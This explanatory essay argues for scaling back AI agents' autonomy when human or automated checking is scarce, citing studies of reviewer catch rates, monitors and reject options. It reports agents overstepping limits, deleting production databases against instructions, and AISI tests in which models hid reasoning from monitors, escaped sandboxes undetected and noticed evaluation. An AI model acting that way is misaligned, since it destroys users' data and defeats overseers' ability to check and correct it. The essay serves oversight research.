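# Scaling back AI autonomy when external verification becomes scarce

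## What it means to tie autonomy to available checking

Tying an AI agent's autonomy to available checking means letting the agent do more by itself when people or other software can check its work, and less when they cannot. The idea draws on older research on systems that decline to answer when unsure, pass hard cases to a person, or drop into a safe state when something breaks. It now matters in practice because agents work at any hour and in almost any number, while human reviewers are limited in number and working hours.

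A small company might leave a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and run software, working overnight. At 3 a.m., while trying to speed up a slow billing report, the agent finds a column in the live customer database that nothing seems to use, and its next step is to delete that column. In the afternoon the company lets it make changes of this size without asking, because an engineer watches the log, sees each change within about ten minutes, and can restore the old version before much has gone wrong. Now the engineer is asleep. If a forgotten invoicing job needs the column, six hours of orders will go through without it before anyone notices. The agent, the database and the change are the same as they would be in the afternoon, but nobody is there to catch a mistake.

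On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a small software company, along with its backups, in a single call to the company's cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Techzine reported that the agent had hit a credentials problem while working in a staging environment (a test copy of the system), then used an access token that was meant for a limited job but carried broad permissions. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Having an engineer read the log every ten minutes is a decent check on changes she can undo, but it would not have prevented this deletion.

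Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent from the coding platform Replit wiped a live database during a code freeze, despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. An agent can break a limit that exists only as an instruction, so the software around the agent has to enforce it.

### The basic terms

An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions through tools or machinery as well as answering questions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes agents based on language models as repeating a loop in which the model plans a step, acts and observes what happened. Ordinary software called the harness turns the model's output into actions, and it can also stop an action until someone approves it.

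The *overseer* is the person or organisation that sets the agent's limits and bears the consequences of its errors. *Autonomy* is the set of actions the agent may take without anyone's approval. It depends on permission, so a very capable agent can have very little of it.

*Verification* means that someone or something other than the agent checks whether an action or result is acceptable. An engineer's review or an independent test suite counts, but an agent rereading its own work does not. Checks miss things, and a check's *catch rate* is the share of bad actions it stops.

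*Verification capacity* is the number of checks of a given quality that people and software can make in a given time. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) define human capacity as the number of decisions a person can meaningfully verify per unit of time, and compare it with the rate at which decisions needing approval arrive. By this definition, an engineer who can properly review six changes an hour still has a capacity of six if she clicks "approve" on sixty. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy*, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, adds that a supervisor needs adequate knowledge of the system, a view of what it is doing, real control over it and the chance to step in on time. The sleeping engineer has the knowledge and the control, but she adds nothing to capacity at 3 a.m. because she cannot see the change or reach it in time.

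A *throttle* is a rule that shrinks an agent's autonomy as verification capacity falls. A(C) is the set of actions the agent may take without approval when capacity is C. Under a throttle, with the agent, task and stakes fixed, A(C₁) must lie inside A(C₂) whenever C₁ is smaller than C₂, and at least some drop in capacity must remove an action from the set. For example, the agent may delete the column without approval at 3 p.m. but not at 3 a.m. It then *holds* the action, leaving it undone until someone can check it, and does other work until the permission returns at 9 a.m.

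### How a throttle differs from other limits

Most published schemes for limiting agents would treat the afternoon and the night alike.

The best-known scale for grading autonomy, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), has five levels defined by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an *operator*, who plans and drives the work while the agent helps on request. At the next level, a *collaborator* shares the planning and work with the agent and can take over at any point. A *consultant* gives direction and preferences while the agent leads. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. At the highest level, an *observer* can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues argue that the level is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. They also propose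 certificates, in which an outside body tests an agent and sets the highest level at which it may run.

A developer would have to renew such a certificate when the agent's technical specification or operating environment changes. Feng and colleagues give the examples of a new database tool and a move from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. An engineer going to sleep doesn't resemble either, and a certificate that lapsed every evening would be useless to the people renewing it. So the autonomy level stays the same overnight, and the agent can still do whatever it could do without asking in the afternoon.

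Other schemes expand an agent's permissions as it proves reliable. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes one with four stages for each skill. The agent first only observes, then produces drafts that a person reviews in full, then produces outputs that a person endorses before they take effect, and finally works alone under monitoring. To move up, the agent must have a correction rate (the share of its outputs that a person had to correct) that is below a set threshold and lower than it was three evaluation periods earlier. It must also pass a validated quality score, if there is one, and a person must authorise the promotion. Demotion is automatic when quality drops. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working system for scientific computing that takes a similar approach. Its agents may freely edit files in the user's own directories, but every workflow they submit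 needs approval, and the developers want evidence of reliability before they relax that requirement.

An agent's track record doesn't show whether anyone is currently checking its work, and it can look better when checking declines. Suppose 10 of an agent's last 100 outputs were bad. A reviewer who reads all of them and misses nothing records a correction rate of 10%. If she is busy and reads only 20, picked at random, she will find two on average, and the recorded rate is 2%. With a promotion threshold of 5%, less checking makes the agent look ready for more freedom. Weber and Taneja recognize this problem and recommend planting known errors to test whether reviewers are still paying attention. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) addresses a related weakness, that the agent's own session often produces the evidence for its promotion. In that paper's approach,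 the user fixes a ceiling on the agent's authority in advance, and performance determines only how much authority is active below it.

Limits can also depend on the stakes. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) suggests that platforms restrict an agent's freedom on high-risk tasks and allow more independence on routine ones. This is sensible, but the overseer has to choose a single classification for the column deletion that applies day and night. If the deletion needs approval, the engineer spends her afternoons approving changes she would have caught anyway, and if it doesn't, the agent makes the same change at night with nobody watching. A throttle avoids that choice. It still requires judgements about stakes, because permissions have to be withdrawn in some order as checking capacity falls, and potential damage is the obvious basis for that order.

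The published design closest to a throttle is the "runtime assurance contract" in Zabolotnii's *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026). Under the contract, human review counts as available only while a qualified reviewer can finish it before a stated deadline, given the length of the queue and the reviewer's load. If that condition fails, the agent must defer or stop, and silence never counts as approval. This covers only actions that already needed approval, while a full throttle also restricts some that normally don't, such as the column deletion. Zabolotnii tested the contract's rules on constructed cases and says these do not establish safety in deployment. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer. When the load exceeds that limit, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

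Two other proposals raise and lower an agent's authority even though the agent itself stays the same, but they respond to different shortages. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent whose position limits shrink in a market disruption, because the evidence that justified them came from calmer markets. The limits can rise again later. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) addresses a shortage of the evidence a bank keeps for an auditor who may arrive six months later. Han defines a gap as the verification required minus the verification available (or zero if that is negative), and argues that a bank can defend only as much delegated authority as its retained evidence supports.

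### The argument for a throttle

The case rests on four premises.

1. *Unchecked actions carry harm that goes unnoticed.* This fails where errors show themselves at once, as when a program does not compile.
2. *Checking is scarce.* This fails if automatic checks become good and cheap enough to cover every action.
3. *Holding an action usually costs less than an unchecked error.* This fails where delay is itself the danger, for instance when the agent is halfway through shutting out an intruder.
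4. *The agent or its surroundings can tell how much checking is available.* This fails if the reviewers on duty have stopped reading what they approve.

If all four hold, then when checking becomes scarcer and everything else stays the same, the agent should do less without approval.

The third premise carries most of the weight, and a little arithmetic shows what it needs. Say an action has probability p of being bad, a bad one costs L, the check has catch rate q, and waiting for the check costs D. Acting now has an expected loss of p × L. Holding costs D, plus the loss from bad actions that the check misses, (1 − q) × p × L. Ignoring the price of the check itself, holding is the better choice when

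D < q × p × L.

If there is a 1% chance of a $300,000 error, a check that catches 80% of errors prevents an expected loss of $2,400. A billing report that stays slow until nine in the morning will not cost the company that much, but a payment system that stays down all night could easily cost more.

Because the formula includes the catch rate, waiting is worthwhile only if a decent check follows. If the morning reviewer has such a backlog that she catches only 10% of errors, the figure falls from $2,400 to $300, and many holds stop being worth it. The argument is therefore strongest for temporary shortages, such as a night or a holiday. If checking is never coming back, a hold is just a refusal, and the overseer has to ask whether the agent should have the job at all.

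The fourth premise is easy to meet in the database case, where a duty roster would be enough, but harder to meet in a busy office. Reid and colleagues list signals that an organisation could track, including the age of the approval queue, the time reviewers spend on each item, how often they override the agent and how many planted errors they detect. The last comes closest to measuring the catch rate. The others can look normal even when tired reviewers approve items without checking them carefully, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that the work of oversight wears down the abilities it depends on.

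### Why checking runs short

For the second premise there is an economic model. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, line up all tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate and give each task i two costs:

- cost to automate = i / K, where K stands for computing power combined with stored knowledge;
- cost to verify = w × t / S, where w is the wage, t is how long an error on this task takes to show itself, and S is the reviewer's stock of experience.

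A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than the wage, and it can afford to check the result when verification costs less than its budget for checking. Catalini and colleagues call the tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check the "Runaway Risk Zone". The delay before a result can be checked might be milliseconds for a compiler error and years for an investment. Computing power grows with every purchase, while human experience grows only as people spend time doing the work or practising it.

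That zone can grow quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the wage and the stock of experience are 1, the delay t equals i (errors in harder tasks take longer to appear), and the budget is 0.4. The firm can then afford to check the easiest 40% of tasks. If K is 0.5, it automates the easiest 50%, so 10% of all tasks run unchecked. If K doubles to 1, it automates every task but can still check only 40%, so the unchecked share rises to 60% even though no one has become worse at checking. Reviewers may also get worse, because automation removes the junior work they used to learn from.

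The model covers years, but the same inequality applies within a single day. At 3 p.m., checking the log takes a few minutes for an engineer who is already at her desk. At 3 a.m., someone has to phone an engineer, who then loses sleep and works slowly the next morning. The cost to verify a small database change now exceeds the budget for it, even though the change itself is the same.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a report that agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 production pull requests (proposed code changes) a week. If each took half an hour to review carefully, the reviews would take 650 hours a week, or full-time work for about sixteen people.

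Still, the model partly assumes its conclusion. Catalini and colleagues count any check that a machine can perform, such as running a unit test, as execution rather than verification, so verification is slow and human by definition. On the wider definition used here, which includes tests, some verification capacity does grow with computing power, and premise 2 is less secure than it appears in the equations. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) offers a reason to think the premise still holds. Even with perfect automatic checking, someone has to specify the right result, and that work grows with how much of the task is new. A test suite can confirm that the billing report still runs without the column, but not whether the company needs the column for next year's tax return.

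Scarcity alone would not lead firms to run agents unchecked, since they could run fewer. Catalini and colleagues say incentives explain the rest. Suppose a check costs $500 and prevents an expected loss of $1,000, of which the firm would bear $200 and its customers $800. The check is worth making overall, but the firm saves money by skipping it. Competitors who skip it gain the same advantage. The damage appears only after the delay t, so until then the firm's output looks higher. Catalini and colleagues give the example of code that passes all its functional tests but contains a vulnerability that nobody sees until something triggers it. Premise 3 compares the cost of waiting with the cost of an error, and a firm that passes most of the cost of an error on to others will give it less weight. The argument for a throttle therefore applies to an overseer who bears that cost.

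Running an agent with less supervision does not get rid of the checking either. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that the labour shifts to other tasks. Before the agent starts, someone has to decide what it may touch and which actions need confirmation. While it runs, the system has to keep enough evidence for someone to notice trouble and step in. Afterwards, someone has to validate the result and repair any damage, and if there is a dispute, the organisation needs records and a way for the affected person to complain. If a company drops approvals to save its engineer's time, she may spend that time restoring data instead.

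Checking capacity therefore depends on when the check can happen. At 3 a.m. the company has no one to stop the deletion, but someone can inspect it at nine. That is soon enough for a change the company can still reverse at nine, but not for the PocketOS deletion. A throttle therefore has to count the checking available in time to prevent the harm. Public documents give little detail about this. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 of them, mostly research papers on agents, and found that 40 clearly explained how the agent's tools work. Only 6 made clear where a checkpoint sits relative to a consequential action, 4 showed that the validator was independent of the agent, and 2 described how to recover from a bad action. The counts are rough because one person did the main coding and the sample was hand-picked, and a system may well have controls that its documentation leaves out.

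## How much checking is really available

Scaling back AI autonomy when verification is scarce requires a measure of verification capacity. The number of reviewers on duty is a poor measure because it leaves out how long each check takes and how often a check stops anything bad. Robotics researchers studied the question of time more than twenty years ago because they wanted one person to run several robots at once.

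### How many agents one person can supervise

In 2003 Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a measure called *fan-out*, an estimate of how many robots one person can operate effectively at the same time. It depends on two quantities. Neglect tolerance, NT, is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction effort, IE, is roughly the time the operator spends on the robot each time she returns to it. Each robot takes up a share IE / (IE + NT) of her time, and fan-out is the inverse of that share:

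FO = (IE + NT) / IE = 1 + NT / IE.

Suppose a coding agent can safely work for 30 minutes between checks, and each check takes an engineer 5 minutes. While that agent works, she can check six others, so she can supervise seven in all. If the changes become harder to read and each check takes 10 minutes, she can supervise only four.

Restricting an agent's permissions can raise fan-out by increasing NT. An agent that may edit only files with backups can run longer before an unseen mistake does serious damage than one that may delete database columns. If removing permission to delete extends the safe interval from 30 minutes to 60, the same engineer can supervise thirteen agents, but each agent does less. Olsen and Goodrich point out that an operator can neglect a slow robot for longer simply because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, and that it also gets less done.

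Seven is a generous upper bound. The formula leaves out the time the engineer needs to remember what each agent was doing, and Olsen and Goodrich expect interaction effort to rise as the number of robots grows. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that when Olsen and Wood had people direct simulated robots in a search task for *Fan-out*, the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. Olsen and Wood suspected the number depends heavily on the task.

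Waiting lowers the bound further. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, simulated one operator controlling several unmanned aircraft. An aircraft may have to wait while the operator deals with another one or works out what the waiting aircraft has been doing. The longest waits occurred because the operator lost track of the situation. Including all the waits cut the predicted number of aircraft an operator could control by up to 67%. Even when the operator stepped in only for exceptions, the prediction fell by 36%. If the same reductions applied to coding agents, the engineer could supervise four agents instead of seven, or two in the worst case.

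A low average workload doesn't limit how many alerts reach an operator at once or how long each one waits. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on robot learning, used measurements from a single robot to estimate the load on an operator shared by ten. In the most demanding task, which involved a test tube, a robot needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds of running, so ten robots would occupy the operator about 31% of the time on average.

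The amount of checking an agent needs is also hard to guess from its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy working alone differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed a human review rate of 39.2% and the other 29.6%, so the first would take about a third more of a reviewer's time.

Fan-out was designed for robots whose problems are usually visible. The simplest robot in Olsen and Goodrich's paper drives until it meets a tree and then stops. They also mention a harder case, a robot that approaches its target quickly but is heading into a dead end. Coding agents are often in that position. An agent that has just deleted a column the company needs looks as productive as one that has deleted a useless column. Fan-out gives the number of times the engineer can look at the agents' work, but she still has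 to recognise the mistake when she does.

### What a check catches

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published by the AI company Anthropic in August 2026, reports the largest test so far of how well people do this. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and in auto mode an automated classifier approves or blocks each action in place of the user. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they worked in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

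The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked it in 937 (89%). In 800 cases the classifier blocked a command the tester had approved, and in 6 the tester rejected one the classifier let through. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

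The 13.6% catch rate may not hold at a real company. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than an engineer working on her own database, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The commands were also obviously dangerous, so the study provides little evidence about commands that look ordinary and are dangerous only because of something elsewhere in the company, such as a forgotten invoicing job. A classifier that blocked everything would score 100%, so the 89% would be more informative with a false-alarm rate, which Anthropic doesn't give for this study.

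Anthropic was also arguing for a setting it was about to turn on for most of its customers. Still, the artificial surroundings would need to have a very large effect to explain a gap of 800 to 6. They don't easily explain the decline within sessions either, because the early and late prompts appeared in the same surroundings. Some of that decline could be a selection effect, if the people who got through fifty prompts had clicked quickly from the start.

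Evidence from real projects supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, but most commands are harmless, so a perfectly careful user might approve about as many. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests they read plans more closely, although people also reject plans because they want a different one.

Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. It found a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. In these sessions people were working on their own code, but they had also chosen their own settings, and the two groups may have been doing different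 kinds of work.

Oversight can fail even when people pay attention. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure. They ran generic checks, but they needed evidence about the specific change.

### Why more prompts can mean less checking

*Effective capacity* is the number of checks multiplied by their catch rate, which gives the number of perfect checks that would catch as many problems. Suppose an engineer reads 40 prompts a day and catches 17% of the bad ones. Her effective capacity is 40 × 0.17 = 6.8. If the company then sets the agent to ask about nearly everything, and she gets 120 prompts a day and her catch rate falls to 5%, her effective capacity drops to 120 × 0.05 = 6, even though she reads three times as many prompts.

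This assumes that the low rate lasts all day. If she starts each morning at 17% and falls to 5% only after the fiftieth prompt, her effective capacity is 50 × 0.17 + 70 × 0.05 = 12 perfect checks, which is higher than before. But the 80 extra prompts are mostly about harmless actions, since the original 40 already covered the dangerous ones. Her average catch rate over all 120 prompts is 10%, so if the dangerous actions turn up at random times of day, she now stops 10% of them, down from 17%.

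*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same point by comparing two guards for a coding agent. One sends five actions a day to a human reviewer and the other sends five hundred. According to the paper, most people pick the second as safer, although it is far more likely to exhaust the reviewer. The paper therefore treats human attention as a budget, to be used on the actions where it does the most good.

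In that paper, reviewers also labelled 125 agent actions by risk, and their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Two honest reviewers can therefore report different catch rates from the same day's log because they disagree about which actions were bad. The overseer has to settle which actions count as bad before measuring the catch rate.

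### Tired reviewers and lost skills

A day of prompts tires a reviewer, and years of supervising agents may make her less able to do the job. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, summarise their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer." They start from an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine does more, its operator practises the work less and knows less about the machine's current state, so she is least prepared in the rare cases when she has to step in.

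They argue that with agents this happens in several ways at once. A developer who no longer writes the code becomes distant from it and has trouble finding even simple faults. Someone who learns a field with an agent's help may never know enough to judge the agent's work. Experienced people fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its unit tests.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents on user approval. A tired reviewer approves whatever is fluent and easy to skim, so training on her approvals rewards confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make the next review worse. This happens whenever developers want careful approval but train agents to get any approval, even if no developer intends the result.

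Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they learned how far to trust search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent asks her to authorise steps in a plan that is already running, which takes much more effort to follow. They agree that better tools would help, but only partly, because a clearer log doesn't restore the skill needed to read it.

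Their position paper's evidence for long-term decline comes largely from other kinds of automation and from early studies of chatbots. There is little direct evidence on people who oversee agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), for instance, studied 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at the same technology company, and they gave their agents fairly small tasks. Measurements within a single session seem to support the fatigue effect well, while the loss of skill over years is plausible but mostly unmeasured.

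The difference between fatigue and lost skill matters when throttling an agent's autonomy. The agent's permissions can shrink when overseers tire in the afternoon and return the next morning, but a lost skill takes months to rebuild. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI, which takes hours away from checking. A company that looks only at this week's checking capacity will cut this practice first.

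Systems of several agents reach the limit sooner. Reid and colleagues use *oversight saturation* to describe agents producing more than reviewers can examine, so that the reviewers tire and stop engaging. Review work grows faster than the number of agents, because someone also has to watch what the agents pass to each other. If all the agents can exchange messages, five agents form 10 pairs and ten form 45. An error in one agent's output can become another's input, and by the time it reaches a reviewer it may look like an established fact.

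The start of saturation is also hard to notice. Unlike an overloaded server, which visibly slows down, a saturated reviewer may get faster, because approving without reading takes two seconds. A throttle that counted completed reviews would then give the agents more freedom.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

The overseer plants an error by slipping a bad action, such as a command that would delete a live table, into the ordinary stream of requests. The software does not run the action, even if the reviewer approves it. The share of planted errors that she rejects estimates her catch rate. Anthropic's study used this method once per person, but a company could use it continuously.

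The reviewer's estimated catch rate on planted errors also helps show how many real errors she missed, which can't be worked out from the number she stopped alone. Say she stopped eight real bad actions last month. If she catches 80% of planted errors, there were probably about ten bad actions and two got through. If she catches 10%, there were probably about eighty and seventy-two got through.

Measuring a reviewer's catch rate precisely takes many reviews. If she catches 16 of 20 planted errors, her measured rate is 80%, but her true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. If she catches 160 of 200, the range narrows to about 74% to 85%, but she has had to review 200 actions that would never have been carried out. A small team can't use this method to detect a change between lunch and four o'clock, but it can measure the usual pattern of a working day over several months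 and adjust the throttle to match.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed errors should trigger a break, a change of task or retraining for the reviewer. A throttle would also reduce the agent's permissions. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, which a manager could turn into a performance score. If reviewers know that their pay depends on catching planted errors, they will learn to spot those, and the results will become a poor measure of how well they catch real ones.

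### Automated checkers

Automated checkers are the obvious way to add capacity, because software doesn't get tired and a company can buy more of it at any hour. There is plenty of room for them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. In Anthropic's study, the classifier had more than six times the testers' catch rate. When the safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, the classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic says the 7% figure doesn't describe ordinary traffic, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

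It is tempting to multiply the miss rates of several checks together. If an agent introduces a flaw in 10% of its tasks and a checker misses 30% of flaws, only 3% of tasks should end with a flaw that nobody has caught. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, shows what this leaves out. Let b be the chance that the agent introduces a flaw on a given task, and t the chance that the checker misses it. Averaged over all tasks, the chance that a flaw escapes is

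P(escape) = mean(b) × mean(t) + Cov(b, t).

The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive when the agent tends to go wrong on the same tasks where the checker tends to miss the flaw.

To see the size of the effect, suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard.

| | Agent introduces a flaw | Checker misses it | Flaw escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Hard tasks | 18% | 50% | 9% |
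| Average | 10% | 30% | 4.6% |

The averages are the same as before, but 4.6% of tasks now end with an uncaught flaw, about 50% more than the 3% predicted by multiplication. In the extreme case, a second checker has exactly the same blind spots as the first and catches no additional flaws.

This also skews estimates based on planted flaws. If the company plants flaws evenly across easy and hard tasks, it will measure a 30% miss rate. But the agent's own flaws fall mostly on the hard tasks, and the checker misses 46% of the agent's flaws. Ghanem proposes dividing the second rate by the first. A result of 1 means the agent and the checker fail independently, and here the result is about 1.5. To calculate it, someone has to find the agent's own flaws another way, such as through a slow, thorough audit of a sample.

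The effect was found before language models existed. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written independently to the same specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Two papers from 2026 repeated the experiment with coding agents and found many shared failures. Models trained on similar data have an additional reason to fail together, since a model tends to treat the patterns it often produces as normal. Ghanem notes that nobody has yet measured this directly across models that write, defend and test the same software.

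Anthropic's head-to-head counts show that even people and software tend to miss some of the same commands. The classifier let 116 of the 1,053 commands through. If the testers had caught their usual 13.6% of those, they would have stopped about 16, but they stopped 6. Under the study's conditions, requiring approval from both the classifier and a person clicking through prompts would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

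A company can reduce the overlap by choosing checks that work differently. Buying the second model from another vendor helps less than it seems to, because both vendors may have trained on the same public code. Compilers, static analysers (programs that inspect code without running it) and formal proofs fail in different ways from models, but each covers only certain kinds of fault. Human reviewers can also lose their independence if they read the classifier's verdict before looking at the change, because they will tend to agree with it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own judgement first.

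### Agents that are harder to monitor

A checker can start to miss a larger share of problems even though nobody has changed it. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a common arrangement is for one AI agent to monitor another by reviewing the second agent's actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning them.

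*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how this kind of oversight might erode. The institute then tracked the relevant properties in its tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

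One of these properties is how much a model needs to write down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a report on the institute's findings by the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技. The best earlier model could solve problems this way that would take the student about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can't see steps the agent never writes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, but they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

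In another experiment, the researchers had models try to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The monitor saw only the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The researchers used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. Including those, about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The 45% reflects the model's ability as well as the monitor's misses, because some of the other attempts simply failed, and a more capable model will fail less often. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated series of actions.

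A catch rate measured in tests may not hold in ordinary use if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially where bad behaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. OpenAI's researchers expect much the same. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) reports that better base models can do more without written reasoning, and that later training can make models better at controlling what they write. It describes measures of these two abilities as imperfect stand-ins for monitorability.

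If a company limits an agent's autonomy according to its capacity to verify the agent's actions, a routine upgrade to the agent can reduce that capacity. With a newer agent and the same monitor, the same number of checks may catch fewer bad actions, and earlier measurements of the monitor's performance no longer apply. The cautious course is to start the new agent with fewer permissions and test the monitor against it before restoring the rest.

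## Declining to answer when unsure

If an agent could withhold the answers it was likely to get wrong, people and software would have less to check. Researchers call this *selective prediction*, or prediction with a reject option. For example, a machine that can't tell a 3 from an 8 may do better to leave the digit for a clerk than to guess. C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule in 1957 for machines that read characters, and Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) analysed how many errors a machine avoids by rejecting more cases.

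### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and abstaining (giving no answer) costs d. If the machine's best answer has probability p of being right, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p. Abstaining costs d regardless. Answering is therefore at least as good when 1 − p ≤ d, which is the same as

p ≥ 1 − d.

If d is 0.05, perhaps because a clerk can read the digit in a few seconds, the machine should answer only when it has at least a 95% chance of being right. If d is 0.3, a 70% chance is enough. With an 80% chance, answering has an expected loss of 0.2, so the machine should abstain in the first case and answer in the second.

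When the costs are in dollars, d is the cost of abstaining divided by the cost of an error. If abstaining costs $500 and an error costs $10,000, d is 0.05. This is the earlier comparison between holding an action and taking it, in the special case where the later check catches every error.

The machine doesn't need an exact value for p, because an error does harm only if it moves the estimate across the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of d = 0.2, where the threshold is 0.8, so the decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96.

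### Coverage and selective risk

*Coverage* is the share of cases a system answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers. Raising the confidence threshold for answering usually lowers both. For example, a system might have a 99% chance of being right on 40 out of 100 questions, 90% on 30, 75% on 20 and 50% on the last 10.

| Threshold | Coverage | Expected errors | Selective risk | Total cost if d = 0.05 | Total cost if d = 0.3 |
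|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40% | 0.4 | 1.0% | 3.4 | 18.4 |
| 0.8 | 70% | 3.4 | 4.9% | 4.9 | 12.4 |
| 0.7 | 90% | 8.4 | 9.3% | 8.9 | 11.4 |
| None | 100% | 13.4 | 13.4% | 13.4 | 13.4 |

The threshold with the lowest loss is 0.95 when d is 0.05 and 0.7 when d is 0.3, consistent with Chow's rule. Declining too often can be worse than answering every question. When d is 0.3, the strict threshold gives a loss of 18.4, compared with 13.4 for answering everything.

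Further abstentions prevent fewer errors each. Abstaining on the 10 hardest questions prevents half an error per question, on the next 20 a quarter, and on the next 30 only a tenth. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates Chow's 1970 result that the slope of the trade-off between errors and abstentions equals the rejection threshold, d. The system should therefore keep abstaining until one more abstention would prevent only d errors.

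An overseer may be unable to say how bad an abstention is compared with an error, for instance if errors injure patients and abstentions take up doctors' time. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that this doesn't change the form of the best rule. The overseer can set a maximum selective risk and look for the highest coverage, or set a minimum coverage and look for the lowest risk. Either way, the best strategy is to answer when the expected loss is below some threshold and abstain when it is above.

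### Guarantees that don't require an accurate model

Chow's rule requires the true chance of being right, and a neural network's confidence scores may be far from it. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, found a way to limit the error rate anyway. Their method takes a trained network and a set of labelled examples, and tries different confidence thresholds. For each threshold, it counts the errors among the examples that score above it and computes an upper bound on the true error rate. It looks for the threshold that lets the network answer most often while keeping the bound within the overseer's target.

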